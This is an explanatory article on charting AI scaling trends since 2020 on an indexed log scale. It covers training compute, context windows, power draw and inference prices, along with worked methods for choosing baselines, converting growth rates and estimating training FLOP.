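# AI scaling trends on one log scale: training compute, context length, power draw and inference cost since 2020

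## The four quantities and the arithmetic of an indexed log chart

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means building systems with more computing power, more data and larger models. A good part of the recent improvement in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has come from scaling at growing expense. Four of the basic quantities researchers use to track it are the computing that goes into training a leading model, the amount of text the model can take in, the electricity its training draws, and the price of using it afterwards. All four have changed greatly since 2020, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, but by very different factors.

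An indexed log chart shows how far and how fast each of these inputs or prices has moved from its 2020 value. The raw numbers cannot share an axis because they are measured in operations, tokens, watts and dollars, and one of them already runs to 27 digits. Dividing each series by its own 2020 value removes the units. Plotting the results on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, fits their wide range on one chart.

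### The four quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years, as Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. One high-end graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 3090, performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations in a year at full speed, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same card would need some 450,000 years to perform that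 many operations.

The context window is the most text a model accepts at one time, as advertised by its developer. It is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; four tokens make about three English words. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists GPT-3's window in 2020 as 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is a few pages. The longest window Epoch AI lists is 10 million tokens, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025. That is about 7.5 million words, or roughly a dozen copies of *War and Peace*. How well a model uses that much text has to be measured separately.

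Power draw is the rate at which a training run uses electricity, in watts. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* reports that the largest run now draws over 100 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city; in the mid-2010s the record was well under one megawatt. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a run that lasts twice as long at the same power draw uses twice the energy, but its point on the power line stays the same. Ostrovsky's comparison for Grok 4, that its final training run consumed as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans in a year, therefore doesn't give the run's power draw. A site's capacity is the most power it can use, not what a run there draws. Meta expects the first phase of a new data centre to have 1.7 gigawatts of capacity by early 2028.

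Inference cost is the price of running a trained model, and it has no single unit. The simplest measure is the list price, the dollars a developer charges per million tokens for a named model. A second measure, the constant-performance price, is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a given test. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. A third measure is the cost per completed task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses, so a model with a low token price can still be expensive per task if it writes at great length.

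### The index and the log axis

Write X(t) for the value of any of these series at time t. Its index is

I(t) = X(t) / X(2020)

The index divides each value by its 2020 baseline, so it equals 1 in 2020 and has no unit. For context length, the baseline is GPT-3's 2,048 tokens. The 128,000 tokens that GPT-4 offered by the end of 2023 give an index of 62.5, and Llama 4 Scout's 10 million give about 4,900. Because these values have no unit, they can be plotted on the same axis as multiples of FLOP or watts.

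Now suppose that a quantity grows by the same factor g every year. Then

I(t) = g^(t − 2020)

and taking base-10 logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ I(t) = (t − 2020) × log₁₀ g

This is the equation of a straight line. It starts at zero in 2020 (the logarithm of 1) and climbs by log₁₀ g each year, so the slope gives the growth rate. The line bends upward when the growth rate rises and flattens when it falls, though a quantity whose line is flattening may still be growing quickly.

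A linear axis obscures a constant growth rate. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year reaches 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125 and 15,625 after one to six years. On a linear chart tall enough for the last value, the third year's 125 sits less than 1% of the way up, so growth looks flat for years and then sudden, although the rate never changed. On a log axis, each year's growth takes up the same height.

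Because log I(t) = log X(t) − log X(2020), changing the baseline moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If the 2020 value is ten times too low, the chart will overstate the total change tenfold in every later year but still show the correct yearly growth.

### Converting growth rates

Authors report the same growth in several forms, and a chart maker has to get them all into one. The slope on a log chart comes in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, per year:

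OOMs per year = log₁₀ g

The doubling time follows from asking how many months T it takes for growth at g per year to reach 2. Setting g^(T/12) = 2 and solving for T gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g = 5 that is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. The table adds the time a series takes to grow tenfold, 12 / log₁₀ g, because the gridlines of a log chart usually mark powers of ten.

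| Growth factor g, per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) | Time to grow tenfold (months) | Natural-log rate, ln g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 | 17 | 1.61 |
| 13× | 1.11 | 3.2 | 11 | 2.56 |
| 30× | 1.48 | 2.4 | 8 | 3.40 |

Each row is close to a published rate for one of the four quantities. Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train a frontier model (one of the leading models of its date) has more than doubled every year. Training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a constant level of performance falls by a factor of 13 each year. The longest context windows have grown about 30× a year, though Epoch AI measures that only from mid-2023.

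The steepness of a line on a log chart depends on the logarithm of its growth factor, so a 30× line is only about twice as steep as a 5× line (1.48 against 0.70). A claim that one trend is "many times faster" than another therefore depends on whether the comparison uses slopes or growth factors. Roodman and Bye describe the price of AI as falling 54 times faster than the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973. The 54 must be a ratio of slopes, which implies that electricity got about 4.6% cheaper each year, a believable rate. If it were a ratio of yearly factors, dividing AI's factor of 13 by 54 would give 0.24, which would mean that electricity became about four times more expensive every year.

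Small differences in g also compound. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs a year. Over six years, those rates give total growth of about 4,100× and 46,700×, which differ by more than a factor of ten.

A total multiple I over n years converts back to a yearly factor of I^(1/n), which is a quick way to check published figures. Poleg finds that the power draw of the largest training run has grown about twentyfold since GPT-3, with data to August 2026. Over roughly six years, that is 20^(1/6), or about 1.65× a year. Doubling every year would have given 64-fold growth, so the two rates cannot both describe one line from 2020 to 2026. Poleg's chart uses Epoch AI's own database, so the difference probably comes from which runs each series counts and over which years.

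### Percentage falls and natural logs

Roodman and Bye report that prices fall by about 47% per quarter. The annual fall comes from multiplying the fractions of the price that remain after each quarter. A 47% fall leaves 0.53 of the price, so four such falls leave 0.53⁴ = 0.079, and the price ends the year 1 / 0.079, or about 12.7, times lower, which rounds to 13×. In general, a fall of a fraction q per quarter makes the price 1 / (1 − q)⁴ times lower in a year. Adding the four quarterly percentages would give 188%, which is impossible because a price can't fall by more than 100%.

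The paper's other figures follow the same formula. When a level of performance is new, its price falls 66% a quarter, or 75× a year, and two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. The paper describes the later fall as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but the yearly factors differ sixteenfold. On the log chart the slopes are 1.87 and 0.67 OOMs per year, so the early line is nearly three times as steep. It is also easy to mistake a 47% quarterly fall for 47% growth, which gives 1.47⁴, or about 4.7× a year, instead of 13×.

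Changes in natural logs are also easy to misread. Economists often state growth as a change in ln X, often in "log points", because for small changes this nearly equals the percentage change. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses this convention for the list prices of AI models between January 2025 and July 2026. Tracking each model's own price, Zhu finds a fall of 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, the fall is 0.51 a year. Since e^(−0.51) is 0.60, this means the price drops by about 40% a year, not 51%, which is a yearly factor of 1.67×.

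Nor is it 0.51 OOMs. To turn a natural-log rate into OOMs, divide by ln 10, which is 2.303; Zhu's 0.51 becomes 0.22 OOMs per year. Someone who plotted 0.51 directly as a slope on a base-10 chart would show prices falling 3.2-fold a year, almost twice the true factor. (Zhu's rate is still far below 13× after the correct conversion. The two studies measure different things, and no change of units will reconcile them.)

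### Turning a falling price upside down

Training compute, context length and power draw have risen since 2020, while the price of a given level of performance has fallen. Without adjustment, the price index would drop below 1 as the others rose, and few readers can compare the steepness of falling and rising lines by eye. The chart maker therefore inverts the price index and plots X(2020) / X(t), the number of times cheaper that performance has become, so an index of 0.01 becomes 100.

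On a log axis, inverting the price index I produces an exact mirror image of its line, with the same steepness, because log(1/I) = −log I. The price's halving time becomes the inverted index's doubling time. On a linear axis, inversion would greatly change how the data look. Price indices of 0.08 and 0.006 both lie close to zero, while their inverses, 13 and 169, are far apart.

The inverted line shows how much a dollar buys. In the GPQA Diamond example, a dollar paid for about 3 questions in January 2025 and about 2,500 some 18 months later. The chart should label the line in those terms, since a rising line marked "inference cost" will mislead anyone who reads quickly. Averages also need care, because the inverse of an average price is not the average of the inverses unless the chart maker uses the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the logarithms.

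### A working example: Epoch AI's dashboard

Epoch AI built its first dashboard of machine-learning trends to gather figures scattered across many papers, covering training compute, model size, training data, hardware efficiency and investment. The current version, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, is a good example of how to state unlike trends in common units. Each trend has its own card, and a switch at the top of the page shows growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or OOMs per year. Training compute grows 5× per year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 OOMs per year. For the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, the figures are 2.5×, 9 months and 0.40 OOMs, and for chip performance per dollar they are 1.49×, 1.7 years and 0.17 OOMs. All of these agree with the formulas above. The last trend is a price that Epoch AI has already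 inverted, from dollars per unit of performance to performance per dollar.

Because the cards use common units, some of their figures can be combined. When one quantity is the product of two others, its slope on a log chart is the sum of their slopes. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, or 0.54 OOMs. Adding the 0.17 for chip performance per dollar gives 0.71, very near the 0.7 for training compute, which is expected if compute is roughly money spent times computing per dollar. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. The same rule applies to the cost per task, where the falling price per token and the rising number of tokens used have opposite effects.

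Some cards cannot be converted to a growth factor. The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rises by 14 points a year in a straight line on an ordinary axis. The index has no natural zero, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless and the series has no growth factor. The time it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, about 2.1 years, is a duration. The size of the largest AI data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, is a level at one date, and calculating a trend would require an earlier level for comparison.

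The dashboard also falls short of an indexed chart because its cards give slopes over whatever period suits each series: since 2020 for training compute, since 2023 for chip performance per dollar, and since 2024 for chip sales. These slopes can be compared with caution, but an index needs an actual 2020 value for each series, and some of them have no obvious one.

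## Choosing the 2020 starting value and fitting a growth rate

The starting value for 2020 depends on which models the chart maker counts. Epoch AI's table of notable AI models lists 32 from 2020, and the largest took over half a million times as much training compute as the smallest. Several figures from that list could serve as the baseline, and each would give a different total by 2026. The growth rate depends on the choice of models and the method of calculation, but not on the baseline.

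### Which models count

The widest option is to count every notable model. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify through over 5,000 citations, a training cost of at least $1 million, over a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or historical importance, and staff can add others at their discretion. A small university model that qualifies counts as much as the largest commercial one, so a line through all of them tracks the field as a whole rather than the frontier.

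At the other extreme, the chart maker can plot only the largest training run to date. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots this running maximum from Epoch AI's data. This method is easy to explain, but each step depends on the estimate for one model, and an overestimate stays on the chart until another model's estimate exceeds it.

The compromise is to count the top five or ten models at the time of their release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute, while Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses the top five among language models. The exact number turns out to matter little. Epoch AI tried every cutoff from 5 to 20 on models released between 2010 and May 2024, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. The type of model matters much more, as other results from the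 same analysis show:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models (five) | up to May 2024 | 10.9× | 4.0× to 62.6× |

Language models grew faster because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Choosing the last row would produce a dramatic chart, but that row is based on only five models.

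Outliers can still distort a growth rate fitted under a top-ten rule. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017, lowered Epoch AI's estimate of recent frontier growth from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. However, Epoch AI's later table puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of its figure for a translation model from 2016. That is far below the record at the time, so AlphaGo Zero seems to have stopped being an outlier after a revision.

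The other problem is that the first ten models in any dataset are automatically in its top ten. Epoch AI's context-window data start in May 2023, so Llama 2, with 4,000 tokens, counts as frontier even though Anthropic's Claude 2 had come out a week earlier with 100,000. Low early values like this make the fitted line steeper.

### Choosing the baseline

Once the chart maker has settled on a set of models, the 2020 value could be one named model, the record on a given date, an average over the year or the height of a fitted trend line in 2020. For training compute, the figures in Epoch AI's table give these options (the fitted line comes later, with the regression):

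| 2020 baseline | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect on later multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Record at the end of 2020 (GPT-3) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1× |
| Record on 1 January 2020 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8× higher |
| Arithmetic mean of the 32 notable models | 2.0 × 10²² | 16× higher |
| Geometric mean of the same models | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 670× higher |

Both means are poor baselines for a frontier chart, because using them would mean dividing a 2026 record by a typical 2020 model. The baseline should be chosen by the same rule as the later values. The chart should also give the baseline's date, because the 2020 record differs by a factor of up to 2.8 depending on the date used.

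As the index formula implies, a wrong baseline shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. For example, using GPT-3 instead of the January record, the correct baseline, puts the line 0.45 OOMs too low at every date. Such a shift can change which line finishes on top. Over six years, a quantity growing 5× a year reaches 15,625 times its baseline, and one growing 4× a year reaches 4,096 times. If the second quantity's baseline is four times too low, its line ends at 16,384, above the faster-growing one. Ranking the growth rates by the lines' final heights then gives the wrong order, although both slopes are right.

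The choice of starting date has a similar effect. Kiefer (2017) animated a chart of house prices in every US state, indexed to a series of different dates. Each state's line kept its shape on the log scale, but all the lines met at the chosen date, so the chart looked quite different each time. An unusual starting point can also hide a real difference. The Dallas Fed's *Indexing data to a common starting point* sets employment in Texas and the United States to 100 in the last quarter of 2019, and by early 2024 the index is 109.0 for Texas and 104.1 for the United States. Starting from the pandemic low in the second quarter of 2020 would instead give 119.6 and 118.0. Most of the gap disappears because Texas had lost a smaller share of its jobs by then.

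### Calculating the rate

The simplest growth rate uses only the endpoints, converting the total multiple between them into a yearly factor. Regression uses every point. It fits the straight line

log₁₀ X(t) = a + b × t

by choosing a and b to make the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. The slope b is the growth in OOMs per year. Statistical agencies do the same with natural logs, as in UNCTAD's *Calculation methods*. The World Bank's *Methodologies* prefers regression wherever a series is long enough, and notes that endpoint methods ignore everything in between.

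An invented series shows how much this can matter. Suppose these values, in arbitrary units, are for the largest models released each year. They are all powers of two, so their base-2 logarithms are whole numbers.

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 32 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| log₂ of value | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

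From 2021 to 2024 the series quadruples every year. At that rate, the 2020 value would have been 1, so the actual value of 32 is unusually high.

- **Endpoint to endpoint:** 1,024 / 32 is 32, or five doublings in six years. The yearly factor is 2^(5/6), about 1.78×.
- **Record to record:** The 2020 model holds the record until 2023, and the last record is 2,048 in 2025. That makes six doublings in five years, or 2^(6/5), about 2.30× a year.
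- **Regression:** Number the years from −3 to 3, multiply each by its log value and add up the results, which gives 37. Dividing by the sum of the squared year numbers, 28, gives a slope of 1.32 doublings a year, or 2.50×.

Leaving 2020 out of the regression gives a fourth answer. The last column shows what each rate would compound to over six years:

| Method | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Six years at that rate |
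|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint to endpoint | 1.78× | 0.25 | 32× |
| Record to record | 2.30× | 0.36 | 147× |
| Regression, all seven points | 2.50× | 0.40 | 244× |
| Regression without 2020 | 3.48× | 0.54 | 1,780× |

Regression reduces the effect of the unusual first value but doesn't remove it. Each extra doubling in the 2020 figure lowers the endpoint slope by 1/6 of a doubling a year and the regression slope by 3/28, about two-thirds as much. Points at the ends of a series have the most influence on a fitted line's slope, so it is worth refitting without the first point and reporting both results if they differ.

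The regression also gives a fitted 2020 baseline of about 6.1, roughly a fifth of the observed 32. If the data are indexed to 32, the fitted line starts at 0.19 instead of 1 on the same chart. I(2026) is 32 on the observed values and 244 on the fitted ones, so a chart has to use one or the other throughout.

Real series can be just as sensitive to the starting point. In Epoch AI's context-window data, growth from Google's PaLM 2-M (8,000 tokens, May 2023) to Llama 4 Scout (10 million, April 2025) is about 44× a year. Starting from Claude 2, released only eight weeks after PaLM 2-M, gives 14×. The published regression gives 30×.

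### Confidence intervals and R²

Bootstrapping is a common way to measure how much a fitted rate depends on which models are in the data. A program draws a random sample of the same size from the original points, allowing repeats, and refits the line. After perhaps a thousand rounds, the middle 90% of the fitted rates form the 90% interval. Epoch AI used this method for the longest context windows and got an interval of 10× to 50× around its fitted rate of 30×.

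Authors often also report R², the share of the variation in the log values that the line accounts for. It is 1 when every point lies on the line. R² alone doesn't show how precisely the growth rate is known. Epoch AI's regression of training compute for all notable models since 2010 has an R² of 0.60 and a narrow 90% interval, from 4.3× to 5.2× a year. Epoch AI's fit for usable context length has almost the same R², 0.59, but an interval from 200× to 20,000×. The compute fit uses 428 models over about 15 years, while the usable-length fit covers less than a year.

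A high R² does not show that a straight line is the right shape. Epoch AI also fitted lines with a bend, and for the top ten models by training compute, the bent line fitted better than the straight one in every bootstrap sample. Growth slowed around 2018, so a chart that starts in 2020 should use a rate fitted to data from 2020 onwards, even if a line fitted to a longer period has a high R².

The interval covers scatter among the models in the sample but not the choice of which models to include, which can matter more. In the table of selection rules above, the intervals for all notable models and for language models don't overlap. In a monthly series of running maxima, a record that stands for ten months appears ten times, and counting those as ten separate observations in a regression makes the interval much too narrow.

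### Series that start after 2020

Some series have no 2020 value, either because nobody collected one or because none could exist, as with the price of a test score that no model could reach in 2020.

The safest option is to start the line late, but its height on a chart labelled "2020 = 1" still depends on a 2020 value. A series without one belongs in a separate panel with its own baseline, because setting it to 1 in 2023 on the original chart would be wrong.

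An older series can be joined to a newer one to cover missing years. Rickard's list of OpenAI context windows runs from 2018 to 2023, and Epoch AI's data continue from there. Both count tokens, so neither needs rescaling. The selection rule changes at the join, from OpenAI's models to those of all companies. In mid-2023 OpenAI's longest window was about 32,000 tokens and Claude 2's was 100,000, so part of the rise at that point comes from the switch. A dashed segment or a marked break shows readers where the two series meet and the comparison needs care.

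Series in different units need an overlap to link them. Epoch AI had to do something like this for usable context length, which it measured with two benchmarks. It used the 30 models with scores on both to estimate the missing scores for other models. The relationship between the two sets of scores was fairly loose, with an R² of 0.37.

Extrapolating backwards is the worst option because it assumes that the growth rate held in years with no data. At 30× a year, Claude 2's 100,000 tokens in July 2023 would imply a window of two or three tokens in May 2020, when GPT-3 had 2,048. That baseline would be about 800 times too low, which would make every later multiple about 800 times too high. The growth rate's 90% interval gives a range from half a token to 76 tokens. The World Bank does not calculate a growth rate when more than half of the observations in a period are missing. Epoch AI's context-window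 data cover about two years, so that rule would exclude a rate since 2020 based on them alone.

### Calendar years and "year 0"

So far, every series has used calendar dates. Series can also be aligned by the time since their own starting points, which makes sense for technologies from different eras. A slide in the investment firm BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this for the prices of electricity, computer memory and a 75-word ChatGPT response. Each line starts at 100% in year 0, and the horizontal axis runs to 80 years. The ChatGPT line drops fastest, which supports the slide's claim that costs are falling faster for AI than they did for earlier technologies.

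The chart's heading describes the axis as years "since launch", but BOND notes that year 0 is the first year of available data and "not necessarily the year that the technology was introduced". Starting late wouldn't change the curve if prices fell at a constant rate. But prices often fall fastest at first, as Roodman and Bye found for new levels of AI performance, and a late series misses the steepest part. If the electricity or memory data start well after launch, the slide compares ChatGPT's early years with a later, probably slower stage of price decline for the older technologies. The conclusion may well be right, but this chart is weak evidence for it.

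The linear percentage axis adds to the problem, because it squeezes all the largest price falls together along the bottom of the chart.

Calendar years are better for the four AI quantities because the question is what has changed since 2020. If each series had its own year 0, context length in 2023 and training compute in 2020 would start from the same point. After two years, the context line would be at 900 and the compute line at 25, and the chart would omit the slower growth in context length before 2023.

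### What the chart's note must state

- The selection rule for each series, such as "top five language models by training compute at release".
- The baseline in its original unit, with its date, and whether it is a single model, a record, an average or a fitted value.
- The method behind each growth rate, with the dates it covers, the number of models and the confidence interval.
- The first and last dates with real data, and any joined or extrapolated stretch.
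- What zero on the time axis means, if it isn't a calendar year.
- The date of the download, since later revisions can change old values.

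## Training compute: how it is estimated and how fast it has grown

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so most points on the training-compute line are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI makes these estimates mainly by counting the operations that training required or by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they ran. GPT-3 is a good example because enough details are published to use both methods.

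### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a standard model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model predicts a token (the forward pass), each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, which adds four more operations.

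*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. Attention typically accounted for less than 10% of the total in models of that time, according to OpenAI's paper. The compute it uses per token rises with input length, so the omission matters more for models trained on very long texts.

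Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N should include only that fraction. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion parameters, almost nine times as many as GPT-3, but uses about 0.1% of them for each token. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) puts Switch Transformer's training compute at 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's.

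### Counting chips and hours

The other method needs no knowledge of the model itself:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

For GPT-3, Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 NVIDIA V100 chips running for 14.8 days, or about 1.28 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second but achieved only 24.6 trillion, a utilisation of 19.7%. That gives

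C = 10,000 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.197 × (1.28 × 10⁶) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 14.8 days probably came from dividing the total operations by the chips' speed, which would force the two methods to agree. Patterson and colleagues say that OpenAI measured both of those figures, but they don't list the training time among its measurements.

T5, a Google language model from 2019, is a better test. OpenAI's paper gives 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for the largest version of T5, using the operations method. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated 4.05 × 10²² FLOP from the measured speed of 512 chips running for 20 days. Their figure is 23% higher, a difference of less than 0.1 OOMs, which is barely visible on a log chart.

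The chip method is much less accurate when someone has to guess the utilisation. Assuming 30% to 50% utilisation for GPT-3 would have given between 4.8 × 10²³ and 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the correct figure. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

### When developers disclose neither

Epoch AI can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It takes models with known training compute, fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the extra computation when answering also raises their scores.

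By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only one, Inflection-2, has a figure taken directly from its developer's announcement. Eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure.

Epoch AI labels its confidence in each estimate in its database as "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. At 5× growth a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals more than two years.

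### The 5× trend and the record holders

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, for language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used the ten largest and data up to May 2024, also found growth of 5.0× a year after a slowdown in mid-2020, but with a wider interval of 3.1× to 7.3×.

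Epoch AI adds that the trend among the top five has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The record holders give a much smaller total. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is roughly 1,600 times as much. The two models came out 5.1 years apart, in May 2020 and July 2025, so the yearly growth factor is

1,600^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.2

Part of the gap comes from the different time spans. At 5× a year, training compute takes 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold, which matches a trend line from the start of 2020 to about the autumn of 2025. GPT-3 and Grok 4 are 5.1 years apart, and over that period compute would grow about 3,800-fold at the same rate.

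The rest comes from starting the line at GPT-3, which was unusually large for its time and therefore above the trend. It used 2.8 times the training compute of Meena, a Google chatbot that is the next largest of the models Patterson and colleagues compare. Grok 4 may be above the trend too, but the ratio of 3,800 to 1,600 implies that GPT-3 exceeded the trend by a factor about 2.4 times as large.

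Both totals are valid, but they belong on different charts. Combining them by applying the 5× annual rate to GPT-3's compute would give a record of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at Grok 4's release, more than twice the estimate for that model. A 4× rate would give 3.8 × 10²⁶, which is closer.

The record-to-record rate also depends heavily on the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI bases largely on public statements by xAI that it calls "often vague". If the true figure were a third of the estimate or three times the estimate, the growth rate since GPT-3 would be 3.4× or 5.2× a year, respectively.

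### The end of the line

Epoch AI's summary of its main findings names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but this may be out of date. The summary also lists a data centre in New Carlisle as the world's largest, and the capacity it gives matches the site's size in spring 2026. The statement about Grok 4 is probably equally old, so a model released since then may have had a larger training run.

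Developers have enough chips for a training run as large as Grok 4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that is almost enough compute for one Grok 4 run a month. Colossus 2, a newer site owned by SpaceXAI, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, so all of Colossus 2 could repeat the run in about a week at the same efficiency.

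Developers may have had good reasons not to train a much larger model, though. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next step at 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-5, after many people had found its large GPT-4.5 disappointing. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If training compute had grown 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached that level by the end of 2025.

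A flat line after July 2025 could therefore mean either that nobody trained a larger model or that somebody did but released too little information for an estimate. The index in December 2026 is still 1,600 if the record hasn't moved, and about 15,000 if it kept growing 5× a year. A careful chart ends the solid line at Grok 4 and shades the area between those two possibilities. Poleg also warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models can change, so even the last points on the solid line may move.

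### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The chip formula also shows where growth can come from, since total compute rises with each of its terms. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 0.23 |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 0.18 |
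| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 0.15 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74× to 4.62× | 0.62 |

On a log scale, extra chips account for about two-fifths of the combined growth from chip count, run length and chip speed, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for about a quarter. The three growth rates add up to 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, slightly less than the 0.62 for training compute, because some models lack data on one or more of these factors. Epoch AI also found that utilisation improved by about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

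Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4 gives a similar result. GPT-3 took about 3.6 million chip-hours to train and Grok 4 took 246 million, a 69-fold increase. The remaining 23-fold increase in compute must come from each chip doing more operations per hour. Dividing Grok 4's estimated FLOP by its chip-hours gives about 565 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with 24.6 trillion for GPT-3. Part of that rise comes from the H100's higher peak speed, and part may come from better utilisation or from less precise arithmetic, which the chip can do faster.

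### Why longer runs will stop paying

Epoch AI finds that training time for language models among the five largest at release has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), doubling roughly every two years. GPT-3's run lasted about two weeks, and GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days.

This can't go on indefinitely, because a long run ties a developer to old chips and old methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish training by a certain date. Starting later means better chips and better algorithms (which get more out of the same compute), but it leaves less time to train. If progress makes each hour of training more productive at a continuous rate r per year, a run of L years that ends on the chosen date achieves an amount proportional to

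L × e^(−rL)

The first factor rewards a longer run and the second penalises an earlier start. The product is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI's central estimates are that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, so

r = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40

and the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. This is also Epoch AI's own central estimate, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from algorithms, since estimates of their progress range from 2× to 6× a year.

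If training time keeps growing 1.4× a year, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Once training time stops growing, growth in training compute would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6× (5 / 1.4). Compute would then double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2, and grow 13× in two years instead of 25×.

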